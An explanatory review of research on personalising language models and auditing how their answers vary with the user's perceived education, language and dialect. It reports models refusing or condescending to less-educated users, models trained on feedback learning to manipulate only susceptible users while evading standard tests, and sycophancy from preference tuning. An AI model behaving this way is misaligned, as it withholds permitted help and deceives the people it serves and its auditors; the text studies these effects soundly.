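*Personalised direct preference optimisation* (P-DPO) changes the chat model itself. In the version tested by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ten artificial tokens go in front of the user's prompt. They don't correspond to words. They are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and each user's ten tokens are a weighted mix of components shared by everyone. Training adjusts the components, the users' weights and the chat model together to minimise

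−[α log σ(m(u)) + (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))]

where σ(m) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a score difference of m. The difference m(u) is between the chosen and rejected responses, scored as in ordinary direct preference optimisation but with user u's tokens in front of the prompt. The second term repeats the calculation with generic tokens u₀, which later serve anyone the system hasn't met. The number α sets the balance between the two.

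Developers could instead give each user a separate *adapter*, a small set of extra model parameters. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that adapters take up storage and, like personal weights trained from scratch, tend to overfit. VPL, PReF, LoRe and P-DPO avoid this by sharing most of what they learn across users.

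The simplest method stores the user's past writing or choices, retrieves the few most relevant to the current request and puts them in the prompt, without any training for that user. *Few-shot preference optimisation* (FSPO), from 2025, adds a training stage that uses data from many users. Given a few of one user's choices, the model learns to favour what that user picked next, so a new user needs to supply only a few examples.

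| Method | What the system keeps for each user | What happens for a new user |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | An inferred list of numbers, z | The encoder reads some of their choices |
| PReF or LoRe | A few weights on shared features | A small regression fits the weights |
| P-DPO | Weights that produce ten artificial tokens | Generic tokens, until further training |
| Examples in the prompt | Past writing or choices, as text | Nothing beyond collecting examples |

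### A test on the people themselves

Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back about two years later, and 530 took part. Each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B with preference tuning by its developer, Meta. The second was tuned further on PRISM's pooled judgments, and the third used P-DPO with tokens for that participant. The fourth was a generic Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. Some descriptions contained only demographic facts, while others also summarized the person's stated wishes and past choices.

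| Model | Favourite opening answer | Rating compared with generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled judgments | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Generic with a user description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled tuning therefore achieved about three-quarters of the rating gain from individual tuning. The remaining 1.5-point difference was statistically detectable, but when participants ranked the models after full conversations, there was no detectable difference in how often they put each tuned model first. Pooled tuning also achieved most of the increase in participants' hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription. They offered 43 cents more for the individually tuned model than for the generic one, and 33 cents more for the pooled one.

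Length explains part of these results. The tuned models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the model with a user description. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the disadvantage of user descriptions shrank and was no longer significant in the rankings. The individually tuned model kept a significant advantage over the generic one, so its extra length wasn't the only reason people liked it.

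The small gain from individual tuning seems more likely to be due to limited data than to people changing their minds. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. P-DPO, however, had only a handful of conversations from which to learn each person's tokens. The experiment also tuned only an 8-billion-parameter model, and larger models might use the same data better.

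### Better scores do not guarantee better answers

Most work on personal reward models reports *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the user's chosen response the higher score. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared several methods by this measure on three datasets. TL;DR, which contains judgments of summaries, had far more choices per person than the other two, about 2,100 for each training user and 100 for each new one. PRISM had about 22 for each training user and 15 for each new one. In Pref-LaMP, which the researchers built, the task is to predict the title that a particular scientist gave an abstract.

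| Reward model | TL;DR | PRISM | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 73.7% | 77.9% | 85.0% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 66.0% | 65.6% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 74.3% | 51.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 68.4% | 43.6% |

LoRe beat the pooled model by nine points where data were plentiful, but on PRISM the pooled model beat every personalised method. On Pref-LaMP, a variant of LoRe that alternates between training the shared rewards and the personal weights matched the pooled model at 85.0 per cent, but no personalised method beat it. These results fit Chen and colleagues' finding that a few conversations reveal little about a person beyond what the pooled data show.

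A reward model also has to help produce new answers. Retraining a chat model for every user is expensive, so Rezk and colleagues used *reward-guided decoding*. As the chat model writes, each candidate for the next token gets the score

log π(token) + λ × r_u(token)

where π is the chat model's own probability, r_u is the user's reward and λ sets how strongly the reward steers the text. This asks a lot of a reward model trained to compare finished responses, because it now has to judge fragments. One badly scored token can send the rest of an answer off course.

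Rezk and colleagues first tested whether the combined score still ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. Methods with better reward accuracy did only slightly better at this. On TL;DR, reward accuracy and the combined score ranked two methods in the same order only 54 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. LoRe was an exception, since it did well on both.

The second test compared generated titles with the scientists' own using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100. With a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the best reward-based methods all scored about 46, although their reward accuracies differed by 20 points. The model scored 48.9 without a reward model when the prompt included retrieved examples of the scientist's earlier titles. Reward guidance helped a little with the two smallest chat models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters),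 but retrieved examples scored highest with the two larger ones.

The guided titles' similarity to the real titles hardly depended on which reward model had guided them. Scoring each reward model's titles with that same model would have hidden this, because the pooled reward model scored its guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9 per cent of the time.

The prompts contained different information, which may explain why this result seems to contradict PRISM-X, where adding information to the prompt made answers less popular. PRISM-X supplied a description of the person, from which the model had to work out how to answer an unrelated question, while Rezk and colleagues supplied finished examples of the same task. A scientist's earlier titles also share technical vocabulary with the next one, so some of the improvement in shared words may come from topic rather than personal style. Together,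 the results suggest that examples are worth trying for repetitive writing tasks, and that developers shouldn't expect a general profile to improve every conversation.

### Recognising the right answer

Pref-LaMP derives from LaMP, a set of benchmarks that test whether a model can use someone's past writing to produce a headline, a paper title or a tweet as that person would have written it. Ma, Zhang and Zhao used three of its tasks and six others to test whether the difficulty lies in writing a suitable answer or in recognising one. They generated 64 candidates for each request, with the user's profile in the prompt. Picking the candidate closest to the user's reference text gave an upper limit on what selection could achieve. The candidates often included a suitable answer, but selecting with general-purpose reward models achieved at most 23 per cent of the possible improvement over a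 single candidate, and none on the long-answer tasks.

The same study compared personalised selectors on explanations of product and business recommendations, the only tasks where the researchers could construct enough choices for each user. For each trained method, swapping one user's fitted parameters or examples for another's changed the overlap between the selected explanation and the user's own text by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the best personalised method beat the researchers' own profile-only selector by about 0.005.

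The swap result shows that a system with a good profile in the prompt may gain almost nothing from also fitting parameters to the user. It doesn't show that the users wanted the same things, because every candidate already reflected the right user's profile and fitted parameters could add only what the profile had missed. The experiment also drew on at most eight past interactions per user.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise which of two answers suited a particular person. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that met criteria specific to the person asking and one that deliberately missed them. Human annotators scored the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the second kind about 1.5. No model tested identified the answer that met the criteria more than 76 per cent of the time in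 any of the three subject areas. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72.4 and 75.9 per cent.

Those scores are weaker evidence about personalisation than they appear, because the main test withheld the user's profile. Without it, a model could do better than chance only where the personal criteria overlapped with general quality, which they did to some extent. In the culture questions, for example, annotators rated the better answers 4.97 for helpfulness and the worse ones 4.30.

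In follow-up tests, pasting the user's raw history into the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn that history into a list of likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original score. When the reward models were given the true criteria, their accuracy was nearly perfect. Reward models can therefore apply a user's criteria once they have them, but working out those criteria from past questions is much harder. This supports Gârbacea's advice to ask the user, at least when the user knows the answer.

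### Simulated users

Comparisons from real users are slow and expensive to collect, so many experiments use language models to simulate users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* used GPT-4o to simulate the choices of real PRISM participants from their profiles, producing about 110,000 judgments. Another model first revised responses to suit a randomly chosen user's traits, so some of the options differed by design on qualities the simulated users cared about.

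Simulated users provide a fair test of whether a method can recover preferences that exist, because the researcher knows what each user is supposed to want and can create as many comparisons as the method needs. They can't show that real people's preferences are as strong, as consistent or as easy to infer from a profile. This limitation matters, as PReF was less accurate than a pooled model on the real judgments in PRISM.

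PRISM-X measured the gap by repeating the whole experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant based on their demographics, stated wishes and values.

| Judge | Picks the participant's favourite of four models |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Simulated user holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

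The last row compares participants' ratings with the rankings they gave in the same session, and shows that even people aren't fully consistent. The simulations did much better on the overall popularity of the four models, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human results. Four models are few for a correlation, though, and on the comparison that matters most for personalisation, the simulated users who read the real conversations put the pooled model ahead of the individually tuned one, the opposite of the human result.

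Simulated users may be more useful for training models than for evaluating them. FSPO trained a model on more than a million synthetic preferences, and real people preferred its answers to those of the comparison models about 70 per cent of the time. This is the most encouraging result from human evaluation for the methods described here. It doesn't contradict PRISM-X, because FSPO's test did not include a model tuned on a diverse group's pooled judgments, which was the strongest comparison model in PRISM-X.

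### Losses of safety and reasoning

Tuning a model to one person can also make it worse at things that person's choices don't reflect. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) started with a reward model that was good at recognising safe and well-reasoned responses, then tuned it on individual preferences. On the TL;DR dataset, where there was little to gain from personalisation, neither ability changed much. On two other datasets, the model got much better at predicting users' choices but substantially worse at judging safety and reasoning. These losses were in a reward model, but a chat model trained to raise its scores could suffer them too.

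This could happen even with a factorised reward. Suppose a short, wrong answer scores 2 for brevity and 0 for correctness, while a long, correct answer scores the reverse. A user who has mostly chosen short answers might end up with weights of 1 for brevity and 0.2 for correctness, which gives the wrong answer a total of 2 and the correct answer 0.4. If the developer fixes the weight for correctness at 2 for everyone, the correct answer gets 4 and the wrong one 2, and the shorter of two equally correct answers still scores higher. This would be one way to build bounded personalisation into training, provided the reward model scores correctness accurately.

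Personalisation can reduce a model's accuracy even without retraining. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested leading models of the time on tasks where they had to discover a user's preferences and adapt their reasoning to them. In 29 per cent of cases, the personalised answer was worse than a generic one. Accuracy in mathematics fell for every model, while social reasoning held up. The paper's explanation is that satisfying the user's preferences competes with solving the problem. If so, a model could solve the problem first and adapt the explanation afterwards, though some preferences, such as for a particular method, affect the solution itself.

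Some drawbacks come from preference tuning in general, not from fitting the individual. In PRISM-X, the two tuned models together scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than the two untuned ones. Participants tended to rate sycophantic answers higher, and pooling people's ratings doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

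## Audits: when answers change with the user's perceived ability

A model can treat people differently even if nobody has tuned it to them, because whatever they reveal about themselves becomes part of the prompt. Researchers test for this with a simple design. They keep the question fixed, vary the description or the writing of the person asking, and compare the model's accuracy, refusals and tone. For N questions, the effect of a user description u on accuracy is

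(correct answers with u − correct answers without u) / N

Comparing a model's answers under two different user descriptions is often more informative than comparing its answers with and without one, because any description placed before a question may distract the model, whoever it describes.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) give an example of a matched pair in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. One science exam question was about which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. When Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, was given the question alone, it correctly answered "nuclear" and explained why. When the same question followed a short biography of Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village and had little schooling, Claude said it was not comfortable discussing explosives and offered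 to talk about fishing or folk music instead.

### From "sandbagging" to an audit of three models

The best-known early result of this kind comes from Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They placed a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and found lower accuracy for the uneducated user. They called this *sandbagging*, though in AI safety research the word now usually means a model hiding its ability in tests.

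Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that the 2022 experiment covered one test set, used models that outsiders couldn't examine, and reported no baseline. They also repeat a possible explanation from the 2022 paper. Annotators who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so a reward model could learn to score a popular misconception higher when the prompt suggests an uneducated user. The 2024 audit doesn't test this explanation.

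The audit covered GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. Each answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. On TruthfulQA, all three were significantly less accurate when the user's biography described a less educated person or a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography. Accuracy fell most when the user was both. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy fell clearly for less educated users, while GPT-4's small decline was not significant.

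The biographies in this comparison differed in much more than education. The educated native speaker is a Harvard neuroscientist who plays the violin, and the less educated one is Jimmy from Texas, who writes in dialect and fixes old cars. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test, using pairs of biographies with very similar wording and identical hobbies but different levels of education.

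| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
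| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 shows no significant difference anywhere in this table. Llama 3 scored much lower on SciQ with any biography than with none, but the less educated American user got better answers than the more educated one, so the drop looks more like an effect of irrelevant text than a response to education. Claude's answers clearly varied with education: its SciQ score was lower for less educated users than for more educated ones, by 2.4 points for the American and 25.5 for the Iranian.

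Country mattered less for educated users. With biographies based on those of real doctoral students, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no significant differences between the United States, Iran and China. Claude did worse for the Iranian students on both tests, but on TruthfulQA it did better for the Chinese students than with no biography.

Claude's refusals follow a similar pattern. It refused 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. The rate was 3.0 per cent for less educated Americans and 3.8 per cent for educated foreigners, so neither trait had much effect without the other. The refused topics included anatomy, women's health and nuclear power. A refusal counts as a failure to answer correctly, so part of Claude's drop in accuracy comes from withholding information rather than making false statements.

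Poole-Dayan and colleagues also examined the tone of the refusals. They found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of Claude's responses to less educated users, and in under 1 per cent of those to educated users or from the other models. Claude refused one technical question because "it seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", which suggests that it rated the user's ability as low. In other replies, Claude seems to have treated the biography as a character to play. When asked how to beat inflation, it answered in broken English that "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". A model that imitates Alexei's English may also imitate his supposed ignorance. The accuracy scores can't distinguish between these two explanations.

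### A replication that found no difference

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, June 2024) tried to reproduce the sandbagging result and four other published effects of prompt wording. It found no significant difference between the educated user, the uneducated user and no user description. Average accuracy was about 1 point lower with either biography than with no description, and 0.1 points higher for the uneducated user than for the educated one.

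| | Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Vaugrante and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 8B and 70B |
| Questions | 1,817 on misconceptions and science | 750 hand-checked reasoning tasks |
| User traits | Education, English and country | Education |
| Answer format | One of the options and nothing else | Free reasoning, then a final answer |

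Both teams tested Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain their conflicting results. The questions are a more likely explanation, because TruthfulQA questions have a tempting false answer, which reasoning puzzles usually lack. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 were significantly less accurate for less educated users only on the TruthfulQA questions written to exploit models' weaknesses. Room to reason may also have helped the models in the replication correct early mistakes.

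The biographies may matter even more. Vaugrante and colleagues' published examples are a molecular biologist from Texas and Leroy Jackson from Memphis, who left school after third grade. Both are American, whereas Claude's largest losses in the other audit were for less educated foreigners. In one of the replication's sample outputs, Llama 3 8B answers Leroy in the voice of "a simple fella from Memphis" and still gets the question right.

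Statistically, the two results could both be right. If a model answers about 85 per cent of tasks correctly, a difference between two sets of 750 answers has to exceed roughly 3.6 points to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Claude's loss of 2.4 points for the less educated American would not reach that threshold, but a loss of 25 points would be obvious. Pooling all six models lowers the threshold to about 1.5 points but hides an effect that only one of them has. Poole-Dayan and colleagues mark differences as significant at a lenient 10 per cent level, so three or four of the 36 comparisons in their table of less educated users from three countries would pass by chance. But many of the differences are significant at the 1 per cent level, and chance doesn't explain those.

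The replication is therefore good evidence against a general rule that models reason worse for people with little schooling. It provides little evidence about how Claude 3 Opus answers less educated foreigners, for whom the evidence of a large effect remains.

### Newer models

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a related question by giving 15 newer models a test of emotional understanding. In a typical item, Kevin unexpectedly learns he will be promoted, and the model has to say what he is most likely to feel (joy). The user's circumstances should not affect the answer, and the researchers removed nine of the 42 items because some annotators thought they could. The researchers then put a profile of an advantaged or a disadvantaged user in the model's instructions, as a memory feature might.

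| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69.1% | 67.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Six of the 15 models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, one was more accurate for disadvantaged users, and eight showed no significant difference. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of the drop in accuracy came from including any profile at all, as accuracy fell by almost 11 points even for the advantaged user. The profiles also varied family background, wealth and connections, so the gap can't be attributed specifically to education.

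Fang and colleagues reduced the gap by training on 500 preference pairs that rewarded correct answers unaffected by the profile. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, a 5.5-point gap favouring advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap favouring disadvantaged users. The model also became somewhat worse at following instructions, which suggests that models should not always ignore the user.

The direction of the effect also varies. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested predictions about drug side effects. ChatGPT-4o did worse for highly educated personas, and a medical version of Llama 3 was more accurate for personas with less education. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) compared the level of the mathematics and science explanations that four models selected or wrote for students with different Indian and American profiles. After correction for multiple testing, 209 of 928 comparisons showed a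 significant difference. That is far more than chance would produce, but a difference in level could be useful tailoring or a loss of substance.

None of these experiments repeats the TruthfulQA biography test on a leading model from late 2026. They suggest that models released after 2024 are still sensitive to the user, but they don't show how large the original effect would be today.

### Cues in the writing itself

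In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested a cue that is more common than a stated biography, the quality of a user's English. They took real requests for help with writing tasks, originally in Chinese, and used a language model to translate each into English at several levels of fluency. They varied content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling separately, each on a four-point scale. 34 open models answered the same 5,000 prompts, and another model graded the responses against a good translation of the original request.

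The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but they did reproduce weak organisation and limited vocabulary, which is unhelpful for someone who uses a model because their English is limited. A one-point improvement on any one of the dimensions that counted in the final analysis raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5, so moving from worst to best on a single dimension would raise it by about 0.1 to 0.4 points.

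The effects are modest, and the model's view of the user may not explain all of them. A badly organised request is harder to understand, and the translations may have lost some of the original meaning, since human raters gave a sample of them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving it. The automatic grader's scores also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.55). Still, Zhou and colleagues show that users can get worse answers without stating their education or nationality.

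A stated identity and a way of writing can even have opposite effects. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences on sensitive subjects. In some prompts, the user said he was Black, Singaporean or White. In others, the instruction was in African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) or standard English. One model, Gemma 3 12B, failed to complete the sentence more often when the user said he was Black, mostly by asking for a fuller prompt, and less often when the prompt was in dialect. The other model never refused. The dialect prompts had no biography, so part of this contrast may again come from including a biography at all. Either way, an audit that uses only biographies can't predict how a model will treat people who differ only in how they write.

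### What the model represents about the user

Audits observe only what goes into a model and what comes out. To look inside, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to read some property from the model's internal numbers. At each layer, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, h. A simple probe for low education computes

P(less educated) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

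where training chooses the weights w and the constant b from conversations whose users' education is known. Suppose that h is (2, 1), w is (1, −0.5) and b is −0.5. The score inside the exponential is then 1, and the probe gives a 73 per cent probability that the user has little education. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change h and let the model continue. In the toy example, subtracting 1.6 times w from h lowers the score from 1 to −1 and the probability to 27 per cent. If the model's answer also changes, the direction the probe found influences the answer.

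The prototype in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* combines the two steps. Its probes estimate the user's education, age, gender and socioeconomic status. When the user corrects an estimate, the model's internal state shifts as just described. The researchers trained the probes on simulated conversations, so the estimates may be less reliable for real people, whose cues are weaker and more mixed.

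Such methods could help explain the case of Alexei. If Claude's answers improved when researchers raised its internal estimate of his education without changing his biography, that would suggest perceived ability was at least part of the cause. Outside researchers can run this experiment on open models such as Llama, but not on Claude, whose internal numbers they can't access.

### What ChatGPT writes down

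A model's impression of a user normally lasts only as long as the conversation, but memory can carry it into later ones. In October 2026, journalists reporting on *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warned that ChatGPT was building psychological profiles of its users. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users in Europe and the United States, who used their right of access under the EU's data protection law to get their chat histories and then donated them. The histories of 65 participants contained 2,050 memory entries in total.

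Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory" and found that users had explicitly requested only 4 per cent of the memory entries. ChatGPT had created the other 96 per cent unprompted, although the search could have missed requests that were worded differently. The researchers classified 28 per cent of entries as containing personal data and 52 per cent as containing information about the user's mind. Most of the latter recorded wishes or preferences.

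About 7 per cent of the psychological entries concerned the user's knowledge, and roughly half of the people with memories had at least one such entry. One reads "User did not know what a Gantt chart was" (a chart for scheduling projects) and adds that the user then learned. The entry is accurate, but a year later the same person may be managing projects for a living, and a model that gives the entry too much weight would explain the basics again.

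A language model judged that 77 per cent of the entries were direct statements or paraphrases of the user's history, 14 per cent were logical inferences, and 9 per cent had weak or no support. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. The headline figure of 84 per cent "directly grounded" measures word overlap, and an entry can reuse the user's words but still draw the wrong conclusion.

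Dash and colleagues studied individual saved entries, not the newer background process that summarises many chats, and they didn't test whether the entries changed later answers. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that irrelevant stored facts can change answers, but no one has yet tested accuracy with real people's saved memories.

### Explaining at the right level

Even so, a model that ignored how much the user knows would help neither the nurse nor the child in the vaccine example. *Cognitive-Level Adaptive Generation via Capability-Aware Retrieval and Style Adaptation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CLAF that writes answers at a basic, intermediate or advanced level. The levels correspond roughly to primary school, secondary school and university, and someone has to tell the system which one to use.

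CLAF first retrieves facts from a map of concepts, each labelled with a level, leaving out those above the user's level. Preference tuning then teaches the model the vocabulary and sentence structure for each level, and a third component steers its wording towards the retrieved facts. The training examples come from a set of 593 questions, each with three answers meant to have the same core meaning. In an example about buoyancy, the basic answer mentions "sky dancers", while the advanced one gives the formula for the buoyant force.

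With CLAF, Llama 3.1 8B produced an answer at the requested level about 89 per cent of the time, as judged by another model. When the same model had only a few examples in its prompt, it gave almost everyone an intermediate answer, matching that level 93 per cent of the time but the basic and advanced levels less than 30 per cent of the time. On classical Chinese poetry, which was not in the training data, CLAF's match rates fell to 61 per cent for basic answers and 65 per cent for advanced ones. Three primary school pupils and three graduate students compared answers, and both groups chose CLAF's most often, but six people are far too few to support firm conclusions.

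Wang and colleagues checked that the three versions kept the same meaning with an automatic measure of similarity, followed by human review. Similarity is a weak safeguard on its own. Two long answers about vaccines could score as nearly identical even if only one of them included the warning about severe allergic reactions. The different ways an answer can change with the user's level need different tests:

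| What changes | In the vaccine answer | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Germ" replaces "antigen" | A readability formula |
| Truth | "Vaccines stop you getting ill" | Questions with known answers |
| Completeness | The allergy warning disappears | A list of essential points, checked in every version |

Multiple-choice audits, such as the one by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, test whether a model's answers are correct. They can't detect a missing warning, because the model only picks an option and writes no explanation. Readability scores don't measure accuracy, since a false sentence can be easy to read. CLAF's retrieval step changes an answer's content as well as its wording, so CLAF most needs testing for completeness.

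### How often the level is wrong

When nobody states the user's level, a system has to infer it. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) estimates expertise separately for each question, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It uses the text of the question and the way the user typed it, including speed, pauses between keys and use of the backspace key. The idea is that a beginner hesitates over a term like "multilevel queue scheduling" that an expert types fluently.

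Forty students asked 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise on each. ExPerT's estimates of that expertise were off by 0.398 levels on average, with a mean squared error of 0.698. Each error is a whole number of levels, so these averages imply that the system misjudged expertise on 25 to 32 per cent of questions, and was off by two or more levels on 2.5 to 15 per cent.

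Those figures come from fairly favourable conditions. ExPerT had ten earlier questions from the same student, with the student's own ratings, and it did worse with examples from other people. The best earlier method, with an average error of 1.162 levels, is also a weak baseline. About half of the questions came from self-described novices, so always guessing "novice" would give an average error of only about 0.95, which ExPerT also beats easily.

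One student who claimed expert knowledge wrote, "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling". From the text alone, the model classified this as a novice's request because it was so broad, but adding the typing data corrected the mistake. In another case, typing data alone made a fluent typist with little knowledge of chemistry look proficient. Park and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment could also affect typing. A user whose disability slows their typing would have good reason to object to simpler answers.

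Adapting to expertise did make people more satisfied. In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated three responses to each of 522 earlier questions.

| Response | Average satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Without information on expertise | 3.59 |
| Adapted to ExPerT's estimate | 3.98 |
| Adapted to the student's own rating | 4.01 |

The difference between the last two rows was not significant. This is evidence that the estimate worked, but asking students to rate themselves achieved the same benefit without recording their keystrokes. Satisfaction also doesn't measure accuracy or learning, because a novice may be pleased with a simple answer and can't tell what it left out.

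### Replying in the user's dialect

Dialect reveals little about ability, though listeners often treat it as if it did. A model could make the same mistake and simplify its answer, or it could keep the content and reply in the user's own variety of English. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, examined how training affects the second possibility. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and in six other varieties, and measured

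convergence = (difference in dialect between the replies) / (difference in dialect between the requests)

Convergence is 0.1 if a user uses dialect features in 60 per cent of the places where they could occur, the reply uses them in 6 per cent, and the standard request and its reply contain none.

Before assistant training, which includes preference tuning, the open model OLMo 2 7B had a convergence of 0.171 for British spelling and 0.022 for African American English. After preference tuning, the figures were 0.058 and close to zero. The model had not lost the ability to use African American English, because when users explicitly asked for a reply in it, the model used its features at more than half the rate of authentic texts.

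Kou and colleagues also looked for a bias that would not be visible in the replies. They measured how much preference tuning changed the probability of a reply in the user's variety of English, and compared this with the change for the same reply in standard English. After adjusting for how probable each reply was before tuning, they found that tuning favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series of models. The analysis they had planned in advance found a clear effect in only two. Matching British and Australian English also involved only spelling, whereas matching the other two varieties involved grammar and vocabulary, so social prestige may not fully explain the difference.

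They then tried to teach a small model to match its users in moderation. For dialect users, the training pairs favoured a matching reply over a standard one, and moderate dialect over a caricature. For users of standard English, the pairs favoured a standard reply. Convergence rose by 0.173 on dialect features absent from training, with no detectable increase in dialect for users of standard English. But the method failed three of the five criteria they had set beforehand, and a larger model hardly changed. Some dialect remained even when the user asked for standard English. Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers of each variety to decide whether they want such replies.

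### When feedback rewards the wrong treatment

The audits concern differences that nobody intended. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training for user approval can create much more serious differences. They trained chat models on positive and negative feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative or harmful responses. The models learned to recognise these susceptible users from cues in the conversation and give them such responses, while behaving well towards almost everyone else. This happened even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

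Such a small share is enough because a model can respond differently to different prompts. Suppose a susceptible user scores a harmful response +1, any other user scores it −1, and everyone scores a proper response 0. A model that harms everyone averages 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would quickly discourage this behaviour. A model that can reliably identify the susceptible 2 per cent and harms only them averages +0.02, which is better than the 0 it would get by treating everyone properly.

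It also makes the behaviour hard to find. A test that samples users at random would get a proper response 98 per cent of the time, and Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. An audit would have to include users with the cues the model had learned to recognise. The researchers also tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out harmful responses. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

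## Controlled tests: user profiles, warm tone and undue agreement

A user profile can reveal how much someone knows, what they believe and what they would like to hear. This makes it easier for a model to agree with them when it shouldn't. Researchers can test for this the same way as in the audits, but the answers are harder to score because agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault.

### When agreement is warranted

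To allow for this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use seven labels for a user's claims.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Good evidence supports it | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | True in part, but missing something important | Cutting all carbohydrates is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | The Great Wall of China is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Nobody has good evidence for it | Turmeric cures arthritis |
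| Contested | Experts disagree | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Evidence can't settle it | Fasting brings people closer to God |
| Unverifiable | It concerns the user's own experience | My boss yelled at me today |

Among unverifiable claims, they separate ordinary experiences from beliefs that would worry a clinician, such as a large group secretly working against the user.

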